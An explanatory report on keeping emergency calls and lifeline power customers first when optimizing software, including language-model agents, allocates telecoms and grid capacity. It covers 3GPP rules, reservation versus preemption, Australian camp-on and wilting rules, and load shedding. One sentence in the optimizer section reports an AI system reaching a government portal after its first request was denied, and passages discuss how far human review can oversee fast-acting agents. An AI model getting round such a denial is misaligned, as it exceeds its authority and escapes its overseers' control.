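# Guaranteeing priority for emergency calls and lifeline services when optimizing software runs telecoms and power networks

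## What is a priority guarantee, and what kinds of software could break it?

Mobile phone networks and power grids share limited capacity among many users, and both are supposed to give some users priority. In a phone network these are mainly people calling the emergency services, while in a grid they are hospitals and people who depend on medical equipment at home. Software now makes many of the decisions about who gets capacity, usually by optimizing a measure such as cost or the volume of data carried.

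A radio mast covers an area called a cell, which can run out of radio capacity on a busy evening. Suppose a cell has four blocks of capacity free when someone at its far edge dials the emergency number. Because the signal there is weak, the call needs all four blocks to carry about 0.02 megabits of speech per second. At the same moment, four paying customers close to the mast request data, and each could move 5 megabits per second through one block. If the software's score is throughput (the total data carried per second), the data sessions add 20 to the score and the emergency call adds 0.02, so software that maximizes this score correctly will refuse the call.

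A **priority guarantee** is a promise to serve a named class of use before all others, however much this worsens service for the rest. The calls, sites or customers it covers are the **protected class**. The **efficiency metric** is the quantity that the software tries to improve, which here is throughput. Engineers can put the guarantee into the software in two ways. A **hard constraint** is a condition that every permitted decision must meet. If the rule is "admit any emergency call that fits", the software cannot refuse this one to gain the 20 megabits. A **soft constraint** is a condition that the software may break at a stated penalty. If the penalty for refusing an emergency call is 15, the software still takes the data sessions, since 20 minus 15 is more than the 0.02 from the call. If the penalty is 25, it takes the call.

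In power engineering, hard constraints mostly describe physics. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists the balance of power at each point of the grid, equipment limits and battery capacity as hard constraints, and drivers' satisfaction with electric-car charging as a soft one. A priority guarantee fits this scheme awkwardly because physics does not enforce it, so it exists only where somebody has written it in. An overloaded line heats up whatever the software has computed, but a mast with no priority rule can refuse an emergency call and keep working normally.

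### Three promises

People use "priority" for at least three promises, which ask very different things of the equipment.

One is that protected use comes first, as in the definition above. When an emergency call and a data session need the same capacity, the call gets it. Physical equipment can support this if it can recognize a protected request and apply a rule to it. But this promise covers only the order in which requests are served, not how much capacity there will be. A mast without electricity doesn't break it, even though the mast serves nobody.

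Another is that protected use gets service with a stated probability, such as 99.9% of emergency calls connecting. Equipment can support this too, but only under assumptions about demand and faults. Suppose two masts cover the same street and each is out of service 1% of the time. If they fail independently, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If they share a power line or receive the same faulty software update, the figure could approach 1%, which is more than three days a year. The measurement period also matters. If calls are spread evenly over a month, a network could connect 99.9% of them and still fail to connect any for 43 minutes.

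The strongest guarantee is that the network never refuses protected use. No physical equipment can support this unconditionally. If a mast can carry 100 calls and 101 people in its cell dial the emergency number at once, one of them must wait, because there is no lower-priority call to displace. Equipment also breaks, and changes to it can go wrong, as in the September 2025 outage at the Australian operator Optus, when hundreds of emergency calls failed. An engineer can therefore promise only that the network won't refuse protected use as long as the equipment works and protected demand fits within its capacity.

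Software can weaken one of these promises while keeping another. For example, an energy-saving program might switch off the second mast on the street every night. It would still never put a data session ahead of an emergency call, so the order of service would be unchanged. But the chance of finding no working mast during those hours would rise from 0.01% to 1%, and a check that covered only how the software ranks requests would not detect that increase.

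### Three kinds of optimizer

The oldest of the optimizers at issue is the mathematical dispatch program, which decides how much each power station should produce. In its simplest form its authors write down the cost $c_i$ of a unit of power from each station $i$, and the program picks the outputs $p_i$ that make the total cost as small as possible:

$$\min_{p} \sum_i c_i\,p_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i = D, \qquad 0 \le p_i \le p_i^{\max}$$

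Here $D$ is demand and $p_i^{\max}$ is the most that station $i$ can produce. Real programs add limits on every important power line and many other constraints. The large wholesale markets in the United States solve a problem like this about every five minutes. A dispatch program respects a priority only as well as someone has specified it, so a priority can be lost in several ways. The hospital may be missing from the data, or its supply may be a soft constraint with too low a penalty. The problem may also not be **feasible**, meaning that no decision meets all the hard constraints at once, and then a person or a default setting determines which constraint to relax.

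Controllers trained by reinforcement learning work differently, because nobody writes their decisions out as a problem to solve afresh each time. An agent learns from trial and error. At each step it observes a **state**: for the busy cell, perhaps the number of users, their signal strength and the requests waiting. It chooses an **action**, such as admitting a request or switching off a radio band, and then receives a **reward**, a number such as the data carried in the next second. Its **policy** is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, nowadays often a neural network. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ so as to increase the reward that the agent can expect over time:

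$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, R(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

The reward $R$ depends on the state $s_t$, the action $a_t$ and the next state. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one.

Grid engineers are interested in reinforcement learning because wind, solar power and batteries have made the older calculations more demanding, while a trained neural network gives its answer quickly. But Su and colleagues write that conventional reinforcement learning has no effective way of handling constraints, so an agent may try unsafe actions during training or take them in use. An agent in the busy cell that is rewarded only for throughput has no incentive to learn to treat emergency calls differently. Deleting "refuse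 an emergency call" from its list of actions is not enough, because, as Su and colleagues point out, limiting the actions is straightforward but keeping the resulting state safe is difficult. For example, an agent might switch off a radio band at six o'clock, which is a permitted action, and so leave the cell full when someone needs help at seven.

A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, with tools for reading measurements and changing settings. Part of its aim comes from written instructions, and there is no equation an engineer could check to see whether emergency calls come first. The instructions may include a sentence giving those calls priority, but engineers have to test whether the agent follows it. There is some reason to worry that it won't, since agents have sometimes worked around restrictions. Pearce (2026), in *Autonomous networks are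 one thing*, cites an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after a first request was denied.

These optimizers can also work together. A language-model agent may well call a dispatch program as one of its tools, and both must then preserve the priority.

### What operators run today

TM Forum, an association of telecoms operators and suppliers, grades networks from Level 0, where people carry out every changing task by hand, to Level 5, where software runs everything. At Level 2, software measures and adjusts specific units by fixed rules. At Level 3, it adapts to changing conditions in some parts of the network, and at Level 4 it acts on predictions across several parts. When executives graded their own networks in 2025 for IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, the average was 1.9, and only 6% reported Level 4. They expected that share to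 reach 22% within three years. Despite the low average, there is already a good deal of live automation in capacity allocation, the task that matters here. Among operators at Levels 3 and 4, 60% had at least partly deployed software that plans capacity and allocates resources on its own, and 39% of those at lower levels were piloting it.

Efficiency metrics are common. More than 40% of the executives in the same survey judged their automation by energy efficiency, and a similar share by cost savings. One system from Ericsson and the Danish operator TDC NET cut the energy needed to transmit a gigabyte by about 5%. GSMA's *Agentic Network for Mobile AI Era* (2026), from the mobile operators' trade association, lists lower staffing needs and "maximum energy saving while maintaining network performance" among the uses of AI in networks. Deutsche Telekom aims to save 2.5 billion euros a year by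 2030 through AI and automation, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Deutsche Telekom will durch KI-Einsatz Milliarden sparen*. These goals are reasonable, but emergency calls account for a tiny share of a network's gigabytes, so a network could drop every emergency call with almost no effect on its energy per gigabyte.

Deutsche Telekom is also a useful case because it runs a language-model agent on a live network. The agent, RAN Guardian, has worked on the company's German radio access network (its masts and antennas) since November 2025, according to Geelen's *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, a company statement for a trade fair in March 2026. RAN Guardian is a chain of agents, as Geelen explained in the earlier launch statement. One searches public directories and social media for coming events and estimates their size. Another compares the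 expected crowd with the capacity of nearby antennas, watches the network during the event and recommends measures. A further agent carries them out, for instance by reallocating network resources or changing configurations, and records what it did.

In its first month, the system triggered more than 100 such actions on its own at Christmas markets. During the Carnival season in February 2026, it identified around 130 events, each with more than 10,000 people expected, and checked the 611 mobile sites that served them. Five sites reached peak load, and the system adjusted them during the events. The company says managing a major event now takes around a minute instead of hours. Deutsche Telekom does not mention emergency calls in either statement. This does not necessarily mean they are at risk, because a network can rank calls in equipment that the agent does not adjust. But a Carnival parade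 is a likely place for an overfull cell like the one in the opening example, and the agent moves capacity around at these events.

At an industry forum in 2025, Ahmed Hafez, a senior vice president at Deutsche Telekom, said that a human team reviews what the agents do and can stop them at any point, but that the company lets them make most decisions themselves. According to TelecomTV's *Deutsche Telekom outlines rapid progress towards being AI native*, he also said that the agent chooses from a finite list of actions, all of them safe. Such a list is a real restriction, and much easier to inspect than a language model. But whether an action is safe depends on the state of the network at the time, a problem that Su and colleagues raise about grids. Switching off a radio band is harmless at four in the morning but may not be during a parade. Human review also helps less when an agent acts within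 a minute, because the reviewer will often see the action only after it has happened.

Tomás (2026), in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*, reported that by October 2026 Deutsche Telekom was aiming to automate its whole network while keeping human approval for critical changes. How well this protects a priority guarantee depends heavily on which changes count as critical. A change to how emergency calls are handled would presumably count, but a routine capacity change that happens to leave less room for those calls might not.

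Other projects were at an earlier stage. In March 2026 Deutsche Telekom announced MINDR, which is meant to diagnose and repair faults across the entire network. According to Geelen, its first production releases were planned for later that year. Telefónica Deutschland has completed a trial of agents that design network slices, which are portions of a 5G network that each have their own performance terms. Telecompaper's *Telefonica Deutschland joins Blue Planet for concept trial of agentic 5G slicing* describes the trial as a proof of concept.

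Pearce wrote in November 2026 that operators across the industry were deploying agents to analyze data, identify faults and recommend actions, and that letting agents carry out decisions without people was a longer-term ambition. RAN Guardian is therefore ahead of general practice. Pearce reports a debate over how much freedom operators can give an agent if they cannot show what it did or whether it stayed within its limits. In September, TM Forum had urged operators to limit agents' authority and verify their actions (Daws, 2026, *TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents*). Its survey of 130 operators suggests why. *Why trust and assurance are key to AI success* (Newman) reports that 72% were confident that their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence that an outsider could review. The survey found no sign that operators were deploying AI faster than they wrote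 rules for it, but most could not demonstrate that their systems followed the rules.

In power grids, dispatch programs have been in live use for decades, and control-room operators supervise the results. Researchers have applied reinforcement learning to dispatch, voltage control, energy management and car charging, but Su and colleagues found in a 2024 review that agents seldom learned on real equipment. The exceptions were mainly low-risk cases such as building energy systems. For the grid itself, researchers mostly used simulators. Su and colleagues warn that a controller that meets every constraint in theory may still violate some in the field, because the simulated grid differs from the real one.

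## How do telephone networks keep emergency calls from being blocked?

Unlike the overfull cell in the opening example, real mobile networks have several rules for emergency calls, which apply one after another. The phone first checks whether it may contact the network. The network then accepts or rejects the call's request for a connection, and a scheduler divides radio capacity among the accepted connections. Priority at one stage does not carry over to the next, so the operator has to configure each stage correctly. If the caller's own network is down, other rules determine whether a competitor's network carries the call.

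Most of the technical rules come from 3GPP, the organization that writes the international standards for mobile networks. These rules depend on the phone identifying the call as an emergency. Phones recognize numbers such as 112 and 911 and flag the request in their first message. A phone that doesn't recognize a local emergency number sets up an ordinary call, which has ordinary priority, at least at first.

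### Access control

Phones first contact the network on a shared radio channel, without coordinating with each other. If thousands try at once, as after an earthquake, their messages collide and the network can't read many of them. Because it can't simply pick out the emergency calls and serve them first, the network makes most ordinary phones hold back.

In 4G networks, each tower can broadcast a number between 0 and 1, and a phone that wants to connect draws its own random number. Under 3GPP's *4 Access control*, the phone may go ahead if its draw is below the broadcast number, and otherwise has to wait before trying again. If the tower broadcasts 0.3, about 30% of phones get through on their first attempt. Some SIM cards carry special access classes, such as those for emergency services, utilities and the network's own staff, and the operator can admit or bar each class separately.

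Emergency calls from ordinary phones normally bypass the lottery, but the operator can block them too. A separate bit in the broadcast, "Access Class 10", indicates whether ordinary phones may make emergency calls. 3GPP says an operator might want to block these calls during a state of emergency or when one of several networks at the same site has failed. It does not intend access control for normal operation.

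5G replaces the classes with numbered categories of request. Emergency calls are category 2 in 3GPP's *6.22 Unified access control*, and operators may bar any category except 0, which covers a phone's response when the network pages it. Emergency calls do have some protection from mistakes. Operators can define their own categories, such as one for a single app or network slice, but a request that also counts as an emergency stays in category 2. When a congested network tells phones to wait, 3GPP's *5.3.16 Unified Access Control* exempts emergency attempts from the timer. Once an emergency call has passed access control, the phone doesn't check that call's later requests, a rule that 3GPP's *24.501v20.0.0* includes to avoid barring the same call twice.

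An engineer can let the software that tunes a network adjust the lottery number but give it no access to the emergency bit. Lowering the number in a crisis helps emergency callers because fewer ordinary phones crowd the shared channel, but changing the bit would block emergency calls. Denying the software access to the bit is a hard constraint that barely reduces efficiency.

### Admission and preemption

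Once the phone has reached the network, the network has to find capacity for the call. It relies on a label that every connection carries, the allocation and retention priority (ARP). In 5G, 3GPP's *5.7.2.2 ARP* gives this label three parts: a priority level from 1 (the highest) to 15, a "pre-emption capability", and a "pre-emption vulnerability". **Preemption** means ending or shrinking a lower-priority use to make room for a protected one. The capability determines whether a connection may take capacity from lower-priority connections, and the vulnerability determines whether it may lose its own capacity to higher-priority ones.

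A new connection can displace an existing one only if all these settings allow it. Suppose a full cell carries a video stream and a company's data link, both at level 9, but only the video stream is marked as vulnerable. An emergency call arrives at level 1, marked as able to preempt. It can displace the video stream but not the data link, although it outranks both. If the operator had marked every ordinary connection as not vulnerable, the emergency call would get no capacity despite having the highest rank in the cell.

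5G networks reserve one value of the priority label for emergency calls. The part of the network that sets policy supplies this value when a phone requests an emergency connection, according to 3GPP's *5.16.4.7 PCC for Emergency Services*. It also rejects any call over that connection that has no emergency marking, so ordinary apps can't use this priority. 3GPP's *23.501v20.2.0* prohibits giving the reserved value to anything else. The network can therefore recognize emergency calls, but the operator still has to give them a high priority level and allow other connections to be dropped to make room for them.

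A separate scheme, the Multimedia Priority Service, can give officials and rescue workers priority too. National rules determine whether their calls may cut off calls in progress. 3GPP's *5 High level requirements* also recommends limiting the volume of this traffic, for example to a set percentage, so that the public can still use the network. This helps protect emergency calls because most people who dial 112 or 911 are members of the public.

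Once the network has admitted connections, a second number, defined in 3GPP's *5.7.3.3 Priority Level*, ranks them when the scheduler can't meet all their requirements. An emergency call could therefore be admitted by preempting another connection but still get too little capacity for intelligible speech if its scheduling rank is too low. A test that counts only successful connections would not detect this problem.

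### Reservation in numbers

The main alternative to preemption is **reservation**, keeping some capacity free for the protected class. Telephone engineers have long been able to compare the two mathematically, and a small example shows how differently they behave.

In this example, a cell has $N = 20$ channels, each of which carries one call. Engineers measure telephone traffic in erlangs, where one erlang is enough to keep one channel busy all the time. The cell receives $a_o = 15$ erlangs of ordinary traffic and $a_e = 0.5$ erlangs of emergency traffic. If calls last three minutes on average, that is 300 ordinary calls and 10 emergency calls an hour. We assume that calls arrive independently at random, that both kinds have exponentially distributed lengths with the same average, and that callers who fail to connect give up.

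With no priority, every caller faces the same risk of finding all the channels busy. With $A = a_o + a_e = 15.5$, Erlang's formula gives this risk:

$$B(N,A) = \frac{A^N/N!}{\sum_{k=0}^{N} A^k/k!}, \qquad B(20,\,15.5) \approx 0.055$$

Now reserve $r = 2$ channels. The network accepts ordinary calls only while fewer than 18 channels are busy, but accepts emergency calls until all 20 are. In the long run, the number of busy channels rises from $n$ to $n+1$ as often as it falls from $n+1$ to $n$. This condition gives the probability $p_n$ that exactly $n$ channels are busy:

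$$p_n = p_0\,\frac{A^n}{n!} \;\; (n \le N-r), \qquad p_n = p_0\,\frac{A^{N-r}\,a_e^{\,n-N+r}}{n!} \;\; (n > N-r)$$

The constant $p_0$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An emergency call fails only if all channels are busy, which has probability $p_N$. An ordinary call fails if at least $N-r$ channels are busy, which has probability $p_{N-r} + \dots + p_N$.

With preemption, an emergency call can displace any ordinary call. It is blocked only if other emergency calls occupy all 20 channels, so its blocking probability is $B(N, a_e)$, which does not depend on ordinary traffic. The table gives the results for a normal evening and for a surge in which emergency traffic rises tenfold, to 5 erlangs.

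| Arrangement | Emergency calls lost, normal | Ordinary calls lost, normal | Emergency calls lost, surge | Ordinary calls lost, surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No priority | 5.5% | 5.5% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 channels reserved | 0.0065% | 10.1% | 1.4% | 27.4% |
| 7 channels reserved | almost 0 | 28.7% | 0.0067% | 51.5% |
| Preemption | almost 0 | 5.5% refused, 0.2% cut off | 0.000026% | 15.9% refused, 5.3% cut off |

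Two reserved channels work well on a normal evening, reducing blocked emergency calls from about one every two hours to one in 15,000. But the surge makes the emergency blocking rate about 200 times higher, so at 100 emergency calls an hour the network blocks more than one an hour. This happens because two emergency calls fill the reserve, and the next emergency caller then has to compete with ordinary calls that nobody can displace.

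An operator could restore the original protection by reserving seven channels, but the network would then refuse more than half of ordinary calls during the surge. If the operator kept the seven channels free all year in case of a surge, the network would refuse 29% of ordinary calls on a normal evening. Reservation is a statistical promise, the second of the three kinds in the previous section. It holds for the traffic the engineer assumed, and a larger margin means refusing more ordinary calls every day.

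With preemption, about 3 in 10 million emergency calls fail during the surge, however many ordinary calls there are. An emergency call is blocked only when 20 others already fill the cell. Preemption also wastes no capacity. Each call that arrives at a full cell causes the loss of exactly one call, either the new one or one it displaces, so the total lost is the same as without priority. However, the network cuts people off mid-conversation, and some of those conversations may be urgent too.

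Reserving two channels raises the share of all calls that the cell refuses from 5.5% to 9.8%. Optimizing software that is allowed to change the size of the reserve and must minimize the share of calls refused will therefore set the reserve to zero. If emergency calls get priority through preemption instead, the software has no reason to remove that priority under the same metric, but it would if the metric counted only calls cut off in progress.

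Real cells differ from this model in three ways. Emergency calls don't arrive independently, because a motorway crash may prompt dozens of people to call within a minute. People who fail to connect usually redial, which adds to the load. Modern networks also don't divide capacity into equal channels. The caller at the far edge of the cell in the opening example needed four blocks of capacity, so a reserve of two blocks would not have helped.

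One response is to adjust the reserve as conditions change. *Network Resource Allocation for Emergency Management Based on Closed-Loop Analysis*, a 2022 paper by Blessed, Aliyu and colleagues, describes a proof of concept with two levels of automated control. The higher level detects an emergency, sets up a network slice for rescue workers in the affected area and gives the lower level a policy for sharing capacity. The lower level then divides radio capacity between the slice and the public. The researchers used simulations and a laboratory network, so their results do not show how the system would perform in a real disaster. In principle, such a system could avoid the need for a permanently large reserve, but it depends on prompt detection. If it detects a surge ten minutes late, emergency callers have only the small reserve during that time. The slice is also for rescue workers, so people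 calling for help would still share capacity with the rest of the public.

### Using a competitor's network

These priorities don't help if the caller's network is down. Mobile phones can then make an emergency call over another operator's network, even though they can't use it for ordinary calls. Australians call this **camp-on**. In the 5G standards, a phone that can get only emergency service is in a "limited service state". Whether such a phone needs a valid subscription depends on local regulation, according to 3GPP's *5.16.4.1 Introduction*.

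A phone can fail to search for another network when its usual one can't carry an emergency call. If a digger cuts the cable between a tower and the rest of its network, the tower may still have power and transmit a strong signal. A nearby phone detects its usual network and stays with it, although the tower can't pass the call on. The caller would be safer if the tower were completely dead, because the phone would then search for another network.

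**Wilting** solves this by taking the tower off the air. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) made it compulsory from 1 November 2025. ACMA's *Telecommunications (Emergency Call Service) Determination 2019* (2025) requires an operator to wilt a mobile base station that has lost all connection to the core network if the operator can't carry emergency calls from it. The station must then stop providing any connectivity to phones until the connection is back. Stations shared by several operators are exempt if another operator's core network is still carrying the emergency calls.

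A software fault that blocks only emergency calls, while the tower stays connected to the core, does not trigger the duty to wilt, so phones may still see a working network and never try another. Chisholm, speaking for the communications department, told the Australian parliament in *Senate Estimates Opening Statement* that the emergency calls that failed in the Optus outage of September 2025 did not switch to another network. Emergency calls have also failed since the wilting rule took effect. Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026) describes a September 2026 case whose exact cause Optus had not yet explained.

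Camp-on can also be slow. The Australian government and operators have warned customers of delays of up to a minute, according to the technology news site iTnews. A frightened caller who hears nothing may well hang up and redial. In a remote area with only one network, camp-on can't help because the phone has no other network to use.

Where there is a second network, it receives emergency traffic that its engineers may not have planned for. If emergency traffic in the example cell doubles from 0.5 to 1 erlang, blocking with two reserved channels stays low but more than quadruples, from 0.0065% to about 0.03%.

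Energy-saving software could leave an area with no emergency coverage. Two operators might each switch off their tower at night because the other's tower still covers the area for emergency calls. To prevent this, at least one operator has to commit to keeping its tower on.

Camp-on works only on phones that support it, and some don't. The Australian determination requires providers to stop serving phones that can't reach the emergency service over both their own network and others. This is an unusual form of priority, since a customer loses all ordinary service because emergency service doesn't work. Some of these phones need only a software update, and others fail only because of a temporary network problem. The regulator, ACMA, therefore proposed treating fixable phones separately, with a general limit of 42 days before the provider cuts them off, in *Proposed amendments to the Telecommunications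 (Emergency Call Service) Determination 2019* (2026). The draft proposed no change to wilting or camp-on. ACMA has since revised the rules, according to Telecompaper's *ACMA revises rules for blocking phones unable to access triple zero*. From 4 December 2026, a new ACMA technical standard will also require phones supplied in Australia to meet newer industry rules on emergency access, according to Telecompaper's *Australia updates mobile phone standards to strengthen triple zero access*.

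### What the law demands

Legal rules on emergency communication can require four quite different things. A capacity rule sets resources aside, while a priority rule determines who comes first. An access rule obliges the operator to connect the call. A best-effort rule asks only for reasonable or practicable steps. The main rules in the United States, the European Union and Australia combine these in different ways:

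| Rule | What it demands | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications Service Priority (US) | Priority in installing and repairing lines | Enrolled organizations, such as hospitals and 911 centers |
| Wireless Priority Service (US) | Priority for calls, if the operator takes part | Authorized officials and responders |
| FirstNet (US) | Capacity and priority | Police, fire, ambulance and other responders |
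| 911 rules (US) | Access, with reasonable measures for reliability | Anyone calling 911 |
| Electronic Communications Code (EU) | Access, with "all necessary measures" to keep it uninterrupted | Anyone calling 112 |
| Open-internet regulation (EU) | None of the four, but it permits some priority | Internet users in general |
| Emergency call determination (Australia) | Access and priority, with best effort on some duties | Anyone calling 000 or 112 |

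In the United States, the explicit priority programs serve enrolled organizations and authorized users, not the general public. Telecommunications Service Priority, in Appendix A to Part 64 of the Federal Communications Commission's rules, ranks enrolled lines by importance, and companies must repair those lines before others. This can shorten an outage on a hospital's line but does not help a call get through a congested tower. Wireless Priority Service, in Appendix B, prioritizes individual calls. An authorized user dials *272 before the number and moves ahead of ordinary callers in the queue for free capacity. Mobile operators take part voluntarily. In 2022, the Commission revised the rules to let some priority users' calls preempt other calls, except 911 calls.

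FirstNet goes furthest, because it has its own radio spectrum. A 2012 law created the First Responder Network Authority and gave it 20 megahertz for a national public-safety network, which AT&T built and runs. AT&T may sell capacity in that spectrum to other customers, but only on a secondary basis, and responders can preempt them. This combines a reservation with preemption, so little capacity is wasted when responders' demand is low. The law as passed ends the Authority's mandate after 15 years, in February 2027.

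Section 9.10 of the FCC's rules gives 911 callers a right of access by requiring mobile operators to transmit all 911 calls, even from phones they can't verify as belonging to a customer. Section 9.19 requires companies that serve 911 centers to take reasonable measures for reliability, such as backup power and separate circuits. Neither section requires operators to put a 911 call ahead of ordinary calls on a crowded tower or to reserve capacity for it, though operators can use the 3GPP settings to give it priority.

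The European code, Directive 2018/1972, also concentrates on access. Article 109 requires member states to ensure that people can reach emergency services free of charge through 112. Article 108 requires the "fullest possible availability" of voice and internet services in a catastrophic network breakdown. It also requires states to ensure that voice providers take all necessary measures for uninterrupted access to emergency services, but it does not specify how many channels to reserve or whether to cut off other calls. The European Commission has proposed a Digital Networks Act to replace the code.

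The EU's open-internet regulation, Regulation 2015/2120, allows operators to put emergency calls first but does not require them to. It tells internet providers to treat all traffic equally, with some exceptions. Providers may depart from equal treatment to comply with other laws, and they may manage exceptional congestion as long as they treat equivalent kinds of traffic alike. They may also offer specialized services with guaranteed quality, such as telephone calls over a 4G network, if there is enough capacity to do so without harming general internet access.

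Australia's determination is the only one of these texts to give the public's emergency calls an explicit rank. Section 21 requires a provider that carries a 000 or 112 call within its network to transfer it "with the highest priority" to the point where the emergency call service takes over. The determination does not define this phrase further, so it could mean the top admission level, the top scheduling rank, preemption or all of these. The ambiguity matters because, in the surge above, the blocking rates under reservation and preemption differ by a factor of about 50,000.

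The determination also requires operators to keep the networks that carry emergency calls working "as far as practicable", and to have either backup routes in their own network or written arrangements for others to carry the calls. In a large outage, the affected operator must take all reasonable steps not to impede camp-on, and any operator able to carry a camped-on call must carry it. These two duties generally apply when an outage affects at least 100,000 services for more than an hour, with lower thresholds outside the major cities. An outage affecting 50,000 services in central Sydney would not trigger them, but the general duty to carry emergency calls would still apply.

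That general duty has an exception for matters beyond the operator's control that seriously affect its technical ability to carry the call. ACMA's examples include a power cut at the customer's premises and a cyberattack against which the operator took reasonable measures. The examples do not include congestion or decisions by the operator's own software, and an operator would presumably struggle to show that such decisions were beyond its control. The determination also requires a management plan before significant changes that will affect the carriage of emergency calls. This requirement suits a planned upgrade but is harder to apply to software that makes hundreds of small capacity changes a day, none of them significant by itself.

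## How do power grids decide who is disconnected last?

A full phone network can refuse new calls and keep serving existing ones, but a power grid can't refuse new demand in the same way because customers switch things on without the operator's approval. If demand exceeds supply and no spare generation is left, the operator has to disconnect some customers to keep the grid running for the others, which is called **load shedding**. A priority guarantee on a grid is therefore mainly a promise that the protected class will lose power last.

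### Why demand has to fall within seconds

Most large power stations contain heavy rotors that spin in step with each other. Their speed sets the frequency of the grid's alternating current, which is normally 50 hertz (cycles per second) in Europe and 60 in North America. When demand exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of the rotors, and they slow down. Before other power stations respond, the frequency $f$ changes at a rate of about

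$$\frac{df}{dt} \approx -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2E}$$

Here $f_0$ is the normal frequency, $\Delta P$ is the shortfall in power and $E$ is the total energy stored in the rotors. If 2 gigawatts of generation fail on a 50-hertz grid whose rotors hold 200 gigajoules, the frequency falls by 0.25 hertz per second. In about five seconds it would reach 48.8 hertz, where Britain's automatic equipment begins to disconnect customers. Batteries and other reserves normally slow the fall. If these reserves can't stop it, power stations start to disconnect automatically to protect their turbines, which worsens the shortage and can black out the whole grid.

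The first layer of load shedding is automatic because nobody can decide whom to disconnect in five seconds. Relays at substations measure the frequency and disconnect their circuits when it drops below a preset value. Engineers give relays different settings so that the cuts come in steps and stop once the frequency recovers. NERC sets reliability rules for North American grids. Its standard *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* describes these programs as a last resort for preserving the system and requires planners to design them for a shortfall of up to 25% of demand. The standard does not rank hospitals ahead of other customers. Relays respond only to frequency, so any priority depends on which circuits engineers chose to fit with relays and which settings they gave them.

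In the second layer, operators order the cuts. Britain's system operator, NESO, says it can tell local network companies to reduce demand by up to 20% at five minutes' notice, and by another 20% at a day's notice. In Texas, the grid operator, ERCOT, gives each utility a share of the total cut. The Public Utility Commission of Texas says in a filing that the utilities choose the circuits because they know their own systems better than ERCOT or the commission does. The utilities try to rotate the cuts, reconnecting one group of customers as they disconnect the next, so that nobody bears the full burden. Dispatch software usually puts a high price on unserved demand, which helps determine how much demand to shed but not which homes lose power.

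Relays that automatically disconnect circuits when the grid's frequency drops can't reduce demand on a circuit that an operator has already switched off, so utilities keep some relay circuits out of rotating outages. Bluebonnet Electric Cooperative, a Texas utility, sorts its circuits into those with critical customers, those with relays and those that take part in rotating outages. A home on a relay circuit may therefore keep power through days of rotating outages without being a protected site, but it can lose power without warning if the frequency drops.

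### Protection follows the circuit

Utilities usually shed load by opening a switch on a **feeder**, a line or cable that may serve thousands of customers. Everyone beyond the switch loses power. A hospital on a shared feeder therefore keeps its grid supply only if the utility leaves the whole feeder on, including the shops and houses it serves. Otherwise, the hospital needs its own feeder or a generator. Many smart meters can disconnect individual homes, so a utility could in principle cut off the homes near a hospital while keeping the hospital supplied, but the emergency plans for ordinary customers in Texas and Britain disconnect them by circuit.

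The British rules use the term "associated load" for the power that unavoidably reaches a protected site's neighbors. National Grid, which runs several of Britain's local networks, publishes a data set that gives each postcode's rotation group letter. In National Grid's *Rota Load Disconnection*, the letter V means either that a site is on the protected list or that it stays connected only because it shares a circuit with a protected site. Software that used only this field could identify which circuits to leave on, but if it had to disconnect some of them, it could not distinguish a hospital from a neighboring shop.

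People who rely on medical equipment at home generally get much less protection than hospitals. British customers can join a Priority Services Register for extra help, but National Grid says they are still included in rotating power cuts and advises those who depend on medical equipment to speak to their healthcare provider about a plan. Texas has designations for homes with critical-care or chronic-condition patients, public-safety sites and some industrial plants, which can affect how a utility treats them. However, Bartlett Electric Cooperative's *Load Shed Letter from BEC* warns that no designation guarantees an uninterrupted supply and that customers who can't do without power must arrange their own backup. A notice from the electricity retailer Gexa Energy contains a similar warning.

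Backup power avoids the problem of shared feeders. A generator also protects a hospital against a fallen line, which a place on a priority list cannot do. In May 2026, Texas adopted a program to help fund backup power at sites such as hospitals, nursing homes and water utilities, according to Shelby County Today's *PUC of Texas Adopts Rule for Texas Backup Power Package Program* (2026).

### The cost of a long list

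Suppose an area that uses $D = 1{,}000$ megawatts has to shed $S = 300$ megawatts for several days. If circuits carrying $P$ megawatts are protected, the remaining customers have to share the cuts. With perfectly even rotation, each of them is off for this fraction of the time:

$$q = \frac{S}{D-P}$$

| Load on protected circuits | Load left to rotate | Time off for rotating customers | Hours off per day |
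|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | 1,000 MW | 30% | 7.2 |
| 400 MW | 600 MW | 50% | 12 |
| 600 MW | 400 MW | 75% | 18 |
| 700 MW | 300 MW | 100% | 24 |

Suppose a utility has 1,000 megawatts of demand and must cut 300. If it protects 400 megawatts, it can rotate the outage among the other customers, who are each off half the time. If it protects 700, the remaining 300 stay off until the shortage ends. If it protects more than that, it can't cut enough without disconnecting a protected circuit.

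The area sheds 300 megawatts in every row, so a longer list concentrates the same cuts on fewer people. Each addition also lengthens their outages by more than the one before. Protecting a first 10-megawatt feeder means every other customer loses about four more minutes of power a day, while protecting another when 600 megawatts are already on the list means each remaining customer loses about 28 more.

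Lists of protected sites tend to grow because each addition benefits one site, while the extra outage time is spread across many customers. Most additions also look reasonable on their own. A bill introduced in the Texas Legislature in 2021 would have excluded hospitals, nursing homes, assisted-living facilities, hospices, police and fire stations, and critical water plants from rolling blackouts. Protecting all of them could take many circuits out of the rotation.

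Much of the protected power may also go to ordinary customers. Suppose the 400 protected megawatts consist of 40 feeders of 10 megawatts, each serving a hospital that uses 2 megawatts. Protecting these feeders covers 80 megawatts of hospital demand and 320 megawatts of demand from neighboring customers. If every hospital had its own feeder, only 80 megawatts would need protection, and everyone else would be without power for less than 8 hours a day instead of 12.

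Relay circuits reduce the rotating group in the same way. If the utility protects 400 megawatts and reserves another 250 for relays, only 350 are left to rotate, and customers in that group are without power 86% of the time.

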